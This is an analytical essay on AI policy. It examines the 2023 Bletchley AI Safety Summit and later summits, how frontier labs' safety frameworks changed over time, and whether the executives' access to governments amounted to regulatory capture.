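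The three executives who met Sunak at Downing Street probably did not come up with the idea for the summit. According to TIME's later account of the meeting, Sunak invited them to an event that Britain was already planning. The licensing agency that Altman had requested a week before the meeting was a topic at only one roundtable, not an aim of the summit.

In September 2023, Laurie Clarke of Politico offered a rival explanation that gave more weight to Sunak's advisers. Her article, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, traced connections between the government's new AI bodies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people who see extinction from AI as an urgent problem.

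In April 2023, the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for the world to slow the race to "God-like AI". In June, the UK government announced that he would chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Hogarth had invested in many AI companies, including Anthropic, and agreed to sell his personal holdings in businesses that built foundation models. His taskforce chose the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, as one of its first partners.

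Clifford was formally appointed in August, too late to explain the June announcement, but he was already advising the government on the taskforce. In the first week of June he said on television that within two years AI might be powerful enough to help people kill many others. Clifford and Hogarth could therefore influence Sunak before or soon after the summit was announced, and they had much more time with officials than a visiting chief executive. Hogarth later confirmed that the focus on frontier AI was chosen "very deliberately", because these models were the most capable, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

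People outside the effective altruism movement also influenced the taskforce. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, as well as the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Security officials had their own reasons to be interested in biological weapons and hacking.

Independent scientists had been warning about AI since the spring. Dragoș Tudorache, the member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, told ITPro Today that Sunak had become seriously concerned only after the March letter calling for a pause. If so, the labs' chief executives did not prompt his concern, because none of them had signed the letter. By the end of May, both scientists and executives had signed the extinction statement, so their influence on Sunak is harder to separate, and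 he cited both groups.

Sunak also wanted to give Britain a leading role. He hoped for a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). The Express Tribune's *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023), a Reuters report, quotes his ambition to make the country the "geographical home" of AI regulation. The EU was already writing a law, the United States had most of the companies, and the G7 was drafting a code of conduct, but no other government had claimed extreme risks as its subject.

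Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that the prime minister had chosen existential risk as the summit's focus to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7. As an envoy, White had an interest in making the decision sound orderly, but the published introduction to the summit gives the same explanation.

National ambition helps explain why Sunak wanted a summit with its own subject, but it explains less well why he found this subject convincing. He relied on scientists, executives and advisers to judge the danger, and they mostly agreed. The advisers probably shaped the details most, since they worked on the summit for months as its subject narrowed. The executives made the danger more believable, because few industries warn that their own products might kill everyone. But the March letter, Hinton's warnings and Clifford's advice all supported a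 similar focus, so Sunak would probably have chosen much the same agenda without the meeting on 24 May.

### The companies at the summit

The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society organisations, seven international bodies and 40 companies and industry groups. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 20 of the 40 as American. The civil society list includes the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on catastrophic risk. It also includes groups concerned with present harms, such as the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but no trade union. A person familiar with the matter told ITPro Today that Vice President Harris's office had helped get civil society leaders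 invited.

About 150 people attended, 50% more than planned, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, Britain published the Bletchley Declaration, signed by the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China. The declaration acknowledged the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", wording that Sunak had wanted. It also mentioned bias, privacy and fairness, but imposed no obligations on companies.

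In September, Donelan had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October. The chair's summary also lists Inflection. The government published a guide to good practice the same day, describing it as a reference point rather than a policy companies had to follow.

The guide shows how a company's practice could become an official standard. One of the nine categories of practice that officials recommended to the whole industry was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities would make it add safeguards or stop work. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September, and the government acknowledged that several companies were already applying the idea. Researchers outside the companies had also worked on it.

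Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the six policies with the guide's 42 practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*. At least two of their 15 reviewers checked each score. A company received two points for clearly meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

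Only Anthropic had a published scaling policy. Every company met the recommendation to do safety research, though the reviewers suspected this recommendation was too vague. None met the recommendation to prepare to withdraw a model quickly in the worst case. The reviewers worked fast and assessed documents rather than conduct, but they showed that companies could answer the government's request without meeting its standards.

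On 2 November, executives joined Sunak's small session with political leaders. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists participants from ten countries, the EU and ten businesses: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the declaration the day before but was not in this session. Mistral's larger German rival, Aleph Alpha, attended the summit but is not on the session's list.

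The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and governments agreed to build the capacity to do it. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, called this Sunak's "headline win" but noted that Sunak did not explain how it differed from the access to three labs' models that he had announced in June. The agreement included more companies and governments than the June announcement, but it was a statement of shared intentions that did not list models, set deadlines or specify minimum access for testers.

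The wording also created a problem for Britain. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in testing models "developed within their countries" and in working with other governments that had aligned interests. Most frontier models came from American companies, so a strict reading made the US government mainly responsible for testing them. The Bletchley text would not have helped Britain object when the White House asked in 2026 to examine new models first.

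That evening in London, Sunak held a public conversation with Elon Musk, whose company xAI had been in the leaders' session. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) called it the summit's biggest celebrity draw. Sunak mostly asked the questions, and Musk predicted that people would eventually not need jobs. In a video published with Perrigo's report, Musk says he wants an independent referee to observe the leading companies and raise the alarm. xAI presented its first chatbot, Grok, that weekend. The conversation gave Musk publicity that no civil society guest received, but it came too late to affect what governments had agreed.

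Perrigo reported that officials did not try to agree binding rules at Bletchley. But according to the UK government, several guests said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested treating a model as dangerous until somebody had proved it safe, or letting governments test models while companies were still training them. The chair left these ideas for later summits. Tudorache thought it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it".

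Sunak's government was also courting the industry. At a reception in Google DeepMind's headquarters the night before the summit, Donelan told guests that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities.

### Present harms and workers

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, had organised the letter with two campaign groups. The signatories said that small businesses, artists and workers had little say in a closed event that focused on remote dangers. They pointed to people who had already been fired by algorithms or unfairly profiled for loans. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* found similar criticism widespread among unions and civil society groups.

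Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, attended the summit and told Perrigo there had been "complete industry capture of this conversation". She argued that rules written on the industry's terms would entrench the largest companies. But she thought the scope had widened late in the process, and she welcomed the declaration's attention to present problems.

The objection is partly that a two-day summit has limited time, and only one of its four roundtables on risk dealt mainly with harm to society. Officials and journalists may also treat algorithmic discrimination as less urgent if a government describes it as a matter for other forums. And discussing future systems places little burden on the companies, whereas rules on present systems could affect products they already sell.

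The government replied that it was dividing the work and was not ignoring any part of it. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the House of Commons science committee, was not fully satisfied. His committee regarded existential risk as one of 12 challenges, and he wanted to know what the government would do about "the here and now risks", PoliticsHome reported.

Other governments kept working on AI's present harms. Two days before the summit opened, Biden signed an executive order that also covered discrimination and the treatment of workers. On the first day, Harris argued in a London speech that when an old man loses his health care because of a faulty algorithm, the threat is existential for him. The EU was weeks away from agreement on its AI Act. The case for leaving these harms off the summit's agenda was weaker in Britain, where the government had decided against new legislation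 and relied on existing regulators to deal with them.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich have since tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

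In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, looked for evidence outside experiments that growing attention to extinction was crowding out concern about AI's present harms. He examined new policies, internet searches, the online following of campaigners on present harms, and funding for their organisations, and found little sign that these had suffered. His measures cannot show what would have happened without the growing attention to extinction, since ChatGPT was making every subject connected with AI more popular.

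Both results count against the broad claim that one concern drives out the other. They do not settle the complaint about Bletchley, because a meeting has a fixed number of seats even when public attention grows. A union leader who was not invited lost the chance to take part, even if the public worried about automation as much as before.

In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, gave Sunak credit for trying to lead in an area that matters to Britain, despite complaints about the guest list and the "doom-laden" focus. After the event, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill cited as evidence of success the presence of Harris, Ursula von der Leyen and the leading technology executives, and China's participation. He thought, though, that parts of the summit would have looked strange to anyone who did not believe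 that technology companies rule the world.

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought almost everyone accepted the need to work on both kinds of risk and that the argument was over the balance between them. That fairly describes the declaration, but it fits the preparations less well, because the government had explicitly left some risks to be dealt with elsewhere.

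The summit also failed to secure the leading role that Sunak wanted for Britain. BNN Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety to UK* (2023) reported that the US did not want to give up much leadership to Britain. The US announced its own AI safety institute at the summit, a week after Sunak had promised the world's first. The summit's most lasting contribution may be the scientific report that Bengio agreed to lead, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

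### From Seoul to the Paris Call

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Some participants in the leaders' session were asked to report on how they were fulfilling the Bletchley commitments, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The official agenda now included innovation and inclusion as well as safety.

The companies nevertheless made a more precise promise than they had at Bletchley. Sixteen of them agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. The signers included Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates as well as the American labs.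 But each company chose its own thresholds, and the pledge carried no penalty for breaking it.

France dropped the word "safety" from the title of the next meeting, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. There, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Amodei publicly called the summit a missed opportunity, the phrase the unions had used about Bletchley for nearly the opposite reason.

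India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with economic development and access to the technology as its main themes. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Pichai all attended. The companies jointly promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages. These promises were useful, especially for countries that had little say at Bletchley, but they placed no new limit on frontier models.

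If the lab chiefs had controlled the agenda of these summits, catastrophic risk would probably not have lost prominence so quickly while they kept attending. They had just as much access in Paris and New Delhi as at Bletchley, but the host governments' priorities had changed, and so had the government in Washington. Arguably, the labs were also content to follow, since investment suited them at least as well as safety did, though Amodei's complaint in Paris makes that less likely in his case.

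The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron promoted, put safety back in the title. Its first signers joined on 9 November 2026, and The Next Web reported that month that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, though both countries had signed the Bletchley declaration, which was just as weak in law.

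### What became of the company policies

All six companies that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues reviewed eventually published a framework for severe risks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did so in the days around the 2025 Paris summit, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul.

| Company | Scaling policy in October 2023 | First published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | September 2023 |
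| OpenAI | In preparation | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | In preparation | May 2024 |
| Microsoft | Referred to OpenAI's planned policy | February 2025 |
| Amazon | None published | February 2025 |
| Meta | None published | February 2025 |

Others missed the deadline. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signers of the Seoul pledge that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

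Even after a company published a framework, people could still dispute whether it was following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises, because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The politicians could cite a specific pledge, but it gave them no way to settle the dispute.

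Companies also changed the policies as competition grew. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The company instead promised regular public reports on risk and kept a more limited commitment to delay development under certain conditions.

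Kaplan's argument has some force, because a careful company that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful ones. But the original promise was valuable because it would apply even when stopping put the company at a disadvantage. The change is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic agreed to in Seoul, where companies said they would not develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. No outside body can decide whether the new policy breaks the Seoul commitment, since Anthropic sets the thresholds.

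California's SB 53 has made part of the practice compulsory by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Developers may still weaken a framework, but they must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change.

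## Who was left out, and whether the access was regulatory capture

Unions and campaign groups complained that they had little say at Bletchley Park. In Washington that summer, similar organisations had met the president or the vice president, weeks after the chief executives' meeting on 4 May. There is no public sign that these later meetings led to a text the organisations helped to negotiate.

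### The other guests of 2023

Biden met eight people at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco on 20 June. The press pool report kept by the American Presidency Project (2023) names them:

- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology
- Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media
- Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League
- the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Oren Etzioni
- the political scientist Rob Reich
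- the Nobel-winning chemist Jennifer Doudna
- Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy

CNN wrote that Biden wanted a "non-industry perspective", according to the White House's *ICYMI* (2023), a digest of press coverage. That was only partly accurate, since Khan Academy had launched a tutor built on GPT-4 that March. But several guests were well-known critics of the industry. Biden also hosted this group himself, whereas he had only dropped in on the executives. Tristan Harris told KALW (2023), a San Francisco radio station, that they had discussed discrimination, facial recognition errors, disinformation and public funding for useful research.

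The day before, on 19 June, Biden attended two fundraisers, one co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI and a Microsoft director, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023). Engadget's *President Biden meets with AI tech leaders in San Francisco* reported that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, hosted a private fundraiser that Monday. Hoffman had also co-founded Inflection, which signed the White House commitments a month later. Nothing public suggests a quid pro quo, but the critics had no comparable opportunity to spend an evening with the president.

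Vice President Harris met ten leaders of civil rights, labour and consumer groups on 12 July. They included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Sneha Revanur of the youth group Encode Justice. The guests described women denied job interviews because of a biased algorithm and warehouse workers under pressure to skip breaks because they were tracked, according to the White House (2023). Alexandra Reeve Givens, CEO of the Center for Democracy & Technology, opened her remarks with "I know we're short on time", according to the center's *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI* (2023).

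| Date (2023) | Host | Guests | Officials or legislators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Harris; Biden joined briefly | Four chief executives | Nine, including the chief of staff, the commerce secretary and the national security adviser |
| 20 June | Biden | Eight researchers, campaigners and educators | The science adviser and the governor of California |
| 12 July | Harris | Ten leaders of civil rights, labour and consumer groups | The science adviser, the domestic policy adviser and the head of the Gender Policy Council |
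| 13 September | Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer | 22 people, most of them chief executives | More than 60 senators |

Officials who could bargain with companies over security and trade attended the May meeting, but the readout of Harris's July meeting with civil rights groups lists none of them. Nine days after the July meeting, Biden announced commitments that his staff had been negotiating with the companies for weeks. The groups had some influence. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, credited civil society with the idea of public reports on each model, and the October executive order covered discrimination and the treatment of workers. But officials needed only the companies' consent for the voluntary commitments.

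Schumer's meeting on 13 September was the first of nine "AI Insight Forums" meant to help the Senate write a law. The guests included Altman, Musk, Nadella, Pichai and Zuckerberg, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). A list compiled from news accounts by CDIA, the credit-reporting trade association, names Jack Clark as Anthropic's representative. *Private AI summit with senators, titans of tech garners controversy* (2023) counted 14 chief executives among the 22 guests, while other reports counted 13. Shuler, two other union leaders and Wiley also attended.

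Confino (2023) reported in Fortune that the session lasted three hours behind closed doors. Josh Hawley, who was proposing to license AI companies that month, stayed away and objected to letting monopolists advise Congress in private. Schumer replied that Congress had to learn before it legislated, and said afterwards that the guests agreed the government should play a part in regulating AI. The guests could easily agree on this because they did not have to say which rules they would accept.

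Later forums included more academics, campaigners and investors. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year in public spending on AI research and left most questions of regulation to committees. The roadmap did not lead Congress to pass a general AI law.

### What the meeting records show

Britain publishes lists of its ministers' meetings with outsiders. Ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) listed at least 33 meetings about AI with a single guest between April and September 2023 (DSIT, 2023, for April to June; DSIT for July to September).

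| Guest | Meetings about AI with that guest alone |
|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 21 |
| Individual researchers and advisers | 8 |
| Other bodies, such as a school and a privacy association | 4 |
| Trade unions | 0 |

Anthropic had three of these meetings and DeepMind had two. On 29 August the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met Anthropic alone and then held one roundtable for eight other organisations, including the Trades Union Congress, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In June a junior minister had held a roundtable for the Trades Union Congress, the Ada Lovelace Institute and nine other organisations.

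Neither Geoffrey Hinton nor the companies can claim to have been the government's only source of warnings about AI. Hinton met two DSIT ministers on 10 May and discussed "AI risks" with a Cabinet Office minister on 18 May, according to the Cabinet Office (2023). Both meetings came before the Downing Street meeting of 24 May, but Donelan had already met DeepMind and Anthropic in late April.

These lists leave out a good deal. Chloe Smith, who was standing in for Donelan, joined Sunak and the three lab chiefs on 24 May, but her entries omit the meeting. OpenAI does not appear in either list. Two ministers sometimes recorded what was probably the same conversation, and a stated purpose such as "Meeting on AI" doesn't show who persuaded whom.

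The anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption counted the participants in DSIT's meetings on all subjects between April 2023 and June 2024 (*Levelling the playing field Appendices*, 2025). Businesses made up 81.6% of them, academics 7.5%, civil society groups 3.8% and unions 0.3%. At the business ministry that DSIT partly replaced, businesses had made up 80% over the previous four years. Companies had a smaller share, about 64%, of the one-to-one meetings about AI, though that figure counts meetings rather than participants. Since companies dominate these ministries' meetings in general, their lead on AI is not by itself a sign of a special arrangement for AI labs.

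Senior European Commission officials reported 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These figures come from *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The report was published in November, so it doesn't cover the whole year. The group later put industry's share for 2023 at 78% (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings about AI by mid-October, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations, compared with 56% in the previous four years.

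OpenAI had seven of the meetings with members of Parliament. Google alone had ten with commissioners and their staff, almost as many as all civil society groups together. Most of these meetings were ordinary lobbying rather than direct access by a chief executive. The register also left out meetings with many of the civil servants who handle the details. Transparency International's database did not add the Commission's management-level meetings until 2025, according to *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025).

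National governments could be just as open to local firms. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Aleph Alpha had 12 high-level meetings with the German government between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Scholz.

American records are harder to use. Biden's White House published visitor logs, but they list names without employers and rarely state a purpose. They also would not cover meetings held elsewhere, such as in a San Francisco hotel. Lobbying records are a partial substitute. They show that the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them.

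### Influence without corruption

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper that opposes a central AI regulator, notes that the process of regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt one". It adds that teachers, doctors and lawyers whose jobs AI threatens might also try to capture a regulator, to keep AI out.

Dependence on expertise is one route to regulatory capture. Officials who do not understand a technology ask the people who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that in AI those people mostly work for dominant companies with interests of their own. Their advice may be sincere but still biased. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of American AI policy, described witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who mixed "genuinely helpful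 information" with points that suited their employer.

Companies also decide what outsiders can know. OpenAI published much less about how it built GPT-4 than about its earlier models. When its staff met Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament, they demonstrated ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility". They also assured her that they did all they could for safety, a claim she had no independent way to check.

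Prestige is a less visible form of influence. An employee of an EU think tank told Wei and colleagues that politicians like being near "the cool tech CEO", which makes them more willing to agree with him. This applies more to direct access than to a lobbyist's written submission, because the executive's presence is part of the attraction.

People who move between government and companies create another tie. A top aide to Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at his first forum. Such moves can matter even if no official does anyone a favour, because congressional staff who write the first AI rules know that companies will want to hire them. Governments also gain when people leave companies to work for them. Jade Leung left OpenAI to help lead Britain's testing body, which could hardly have tested frontier models without people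 who had worked on them.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. One was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with American civil society organisations and four with European ones, including one in Britain. They spoke to slightly more than 17 people because one interview was with a group. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

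| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Talk to officials directly, in hearings, private meetings or at dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers who in turn advise officials | 10 |
| Information management | Choose what officials get to know | 9 |
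| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for their wealth, fame or expertise | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence what journalists report | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund campaigns or offer favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay decisions through procedure | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

The numbers show what experts talked about, not how strong each influence was, and the list may have prompted some answers. The sample of 17 people, chosen partly through the team's contacts, cannot represent everyone in the field. Still, the ranking suggests that critics who look for payments are focusing on the wrong kind of influence. The chief executives' 2023 meetings fall mainly under agenda-setting, advocacy and status.

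Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count something as capture only if industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest, and in early 2024 there was little policy to judge. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would have disagreed about which outcomes harm the public. Most of them worried that rules would be too weak. Only three discussed rules designed to keep out competitors, and one of those three thought the worry was irrelevant when a training run might cost a billion dollars.

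Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much harsher, calling capture an emergency. They sorted the tactics in 100 news articles into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances, including ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry. Their verdict differs partly because their definition of capture includes private meetings as such, so the White House meeting of 4 May could count as an instance whatever came of it.

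Their method has other limits. The team picked its first 25 articles from a collection about regulation and capture. The two readers of each article at first chose identical labels for only 21 of the 100 articles, then settled their differences by discussion. The paper states that it does not measure how far capture has gone. It is a useful catalogue of what companies do, but it cannot show that the meetings of 2023 produced worse rules.

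### Three explanations of the executives' visits

Some critics think the executives went to governments to get rules that suited them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute spoke of industry capture at Bletchley, and Yann LeCun of Meta accused the leading labs of using safety to keep out rivals. On this view, a lab gains from a licence that only large companies can afford, or from a promise that postpones a law. The former congressional staffer described a subtler version to Wei and colleagues, in which a large company asks the government to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

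A company's support for rules that substantially burden it would count against this explanation, and there is some such support. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. But SB 53 mostly requires what Anthropic was already doing, as we would expect if the staffer's version were right. OpenAI's record fits postponing rules better than keeping out rivals, because in 2024 it opposed a law that was milder than the licence it had requested.

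Accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies that term to companies that allege capture in order to defeat regulation. LeCun's employer gave its models away and had much to lose from a licensing requirement. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" because it supported state laws. An interested party's accusation may still be right, but it needs the same evidence as any other.

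The executives would say that they gave governments an honest warning. They believed that somebody would build very powerful AI, that they could do it more safely than others, and that elected leaders had to know what was coming. Private statements to the contrary would count heavily against them, but the best-known private evidence supports their account. In a 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that the lab they were planning, OpenAI, should strongly support regulation. He had no product to protect at the time.

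Dropping a warning once it became inconvenient would also cast doubt on an executive's sincerity. The clearest example is Altman, who called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025, though he continued to ask for international standards. Amodei has been more consistent, and in June 2025 he publicly opposed a proposal by Republicans in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years. Hinton, who had left the industry, gave ministers much the same warning as the executives, which supports the warning itself but isn't evidence about their motives. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

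The remaining explanation is that politicians drove the access, using the executives to look modern, attract investment and claim a place in a new industry. One of the interviewees, a congressional staffer, thought politicians were drawn to executives because AI was the subject of the moment. Sunak's government announced Palantir's new headquarters in the same press release as the safety summit, and several of Altman's hosts on his world tour asked about business for their own countries.

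This explanation is incomplete, because leaders also asked the companies for things that brought no publicity. Sunak's officials privately asked for model weights. Biden's order made companies report their largest training runs, a requirement that won few votes and no investment. The explanation therefore fits Spain or India better than Britain, and it fits the United States least well.

An executive may believe a warning that also helps the company, and a prime minister may want both safety and publicity. Whether this was regulatory capture depends on the rule that resulted. Britain is the strongest case, since ministers have cited the fear of losing access to models as a reason not to legislate. But the government had decided against a law before the executives came to Downing Street.

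### The fellows whom Open Philanthropy paid for

Washington also heard about catastrophic risk from people other than executives. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI advisers across the capital. Much of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains specialists and pays their salaries while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

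A fellow can have more influence on a bill than a visiting chief executive who speaks for an hour, because the fellow may spend a year drafting hearing questions, choosing witnesses and explaining amendments to a senator. Critics told Politico that the fellows were steering Congress towards a focus on distant catastrophes and towards licences that would help the leading labs.

They also pointed to the foundation's ties to those labs. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

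Open Philanthropy replied that it was separate from Horizon. Horizon has said that it takes no positions on policy, that fellows answer to the offices where they work, and that Congress badly lacks technical staff. The last point is hard to dispute. Outside groups have also long paid for fellowships in Washington, and scientific societies have sent researchers to Congress for half a century.

But a funder can influence policy without giving instructions, simply by choosing which kinds of expert to pay for. This agenda-setting is open to the same objection as a company's, although the foundation was not selling AI. It also funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047 against the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta. A foundation acting for the labs would not have done that. Still, Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was a real conflict of interest, and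 Congress would have needed his money less if it had paid for its own experts.

Technology companies used the same route. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund a group of AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that technical staff in general make Congress less likely to adopt the most extreme regulations, an effect that could improve laws or weaken them.

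### Access after 2023

Sunak was still meeting the industry in 2024. On 8 April he met OpenAI to discuss AI safety and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to discuss Britain's "pro-innovation approach", according to the UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2024* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz was one of the most vocal opponents of AI regulation in the United States, so Sunak was not only meeting people who wanted to talk about AI's dangers.

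Labour ministers were no less accessible. Hassabis attended Keir Starmer's cabinet in November 2024 to talk about AI. The campaign group The Citizens reported in *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services* (2025) that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked Hassabis to "sense check" the government's AI policy. The group knew of nobody in civil society whom Kyle had asked to do the same. Ministers held 90 meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in Labour's first six months, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between Kyle and seven American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in the first quarter of 2025.

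Kyle defended the meetings while announcing an agreement with Google Cloud. "That's how you deliver value for the public," he said, according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*. Their purpose had moved from safety towards growth and public services. The balance across DSIT improved a little, as businesses' share of participants fell to about 69% between July and September 2024, mainly because the department saw more academics.

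Two prominent former British ministers now work with the frontier labs. George Osborne runs OpenAI's programme for governments. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, less than two and a half years after he received Amodei at Downing Street. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs warned that people might see Sunak's appointments as giving the companies unfair access. It barred him from lobbying the government until July 2026, two years after he left office. Sunak said he would give his pay from the roles to charity.

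The jobs are not evidence that Sunak favoured Anthropic in 2023, when his officials were asking it for its model weights. But they are still a problem, because a serving prime minister can now see that a friendly relationship with an AI lab may lead to a job. The United States has similar cases, including that of Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the American AI Safety Institute, who joined Anthropic in 2025 after her institute had tested its models.

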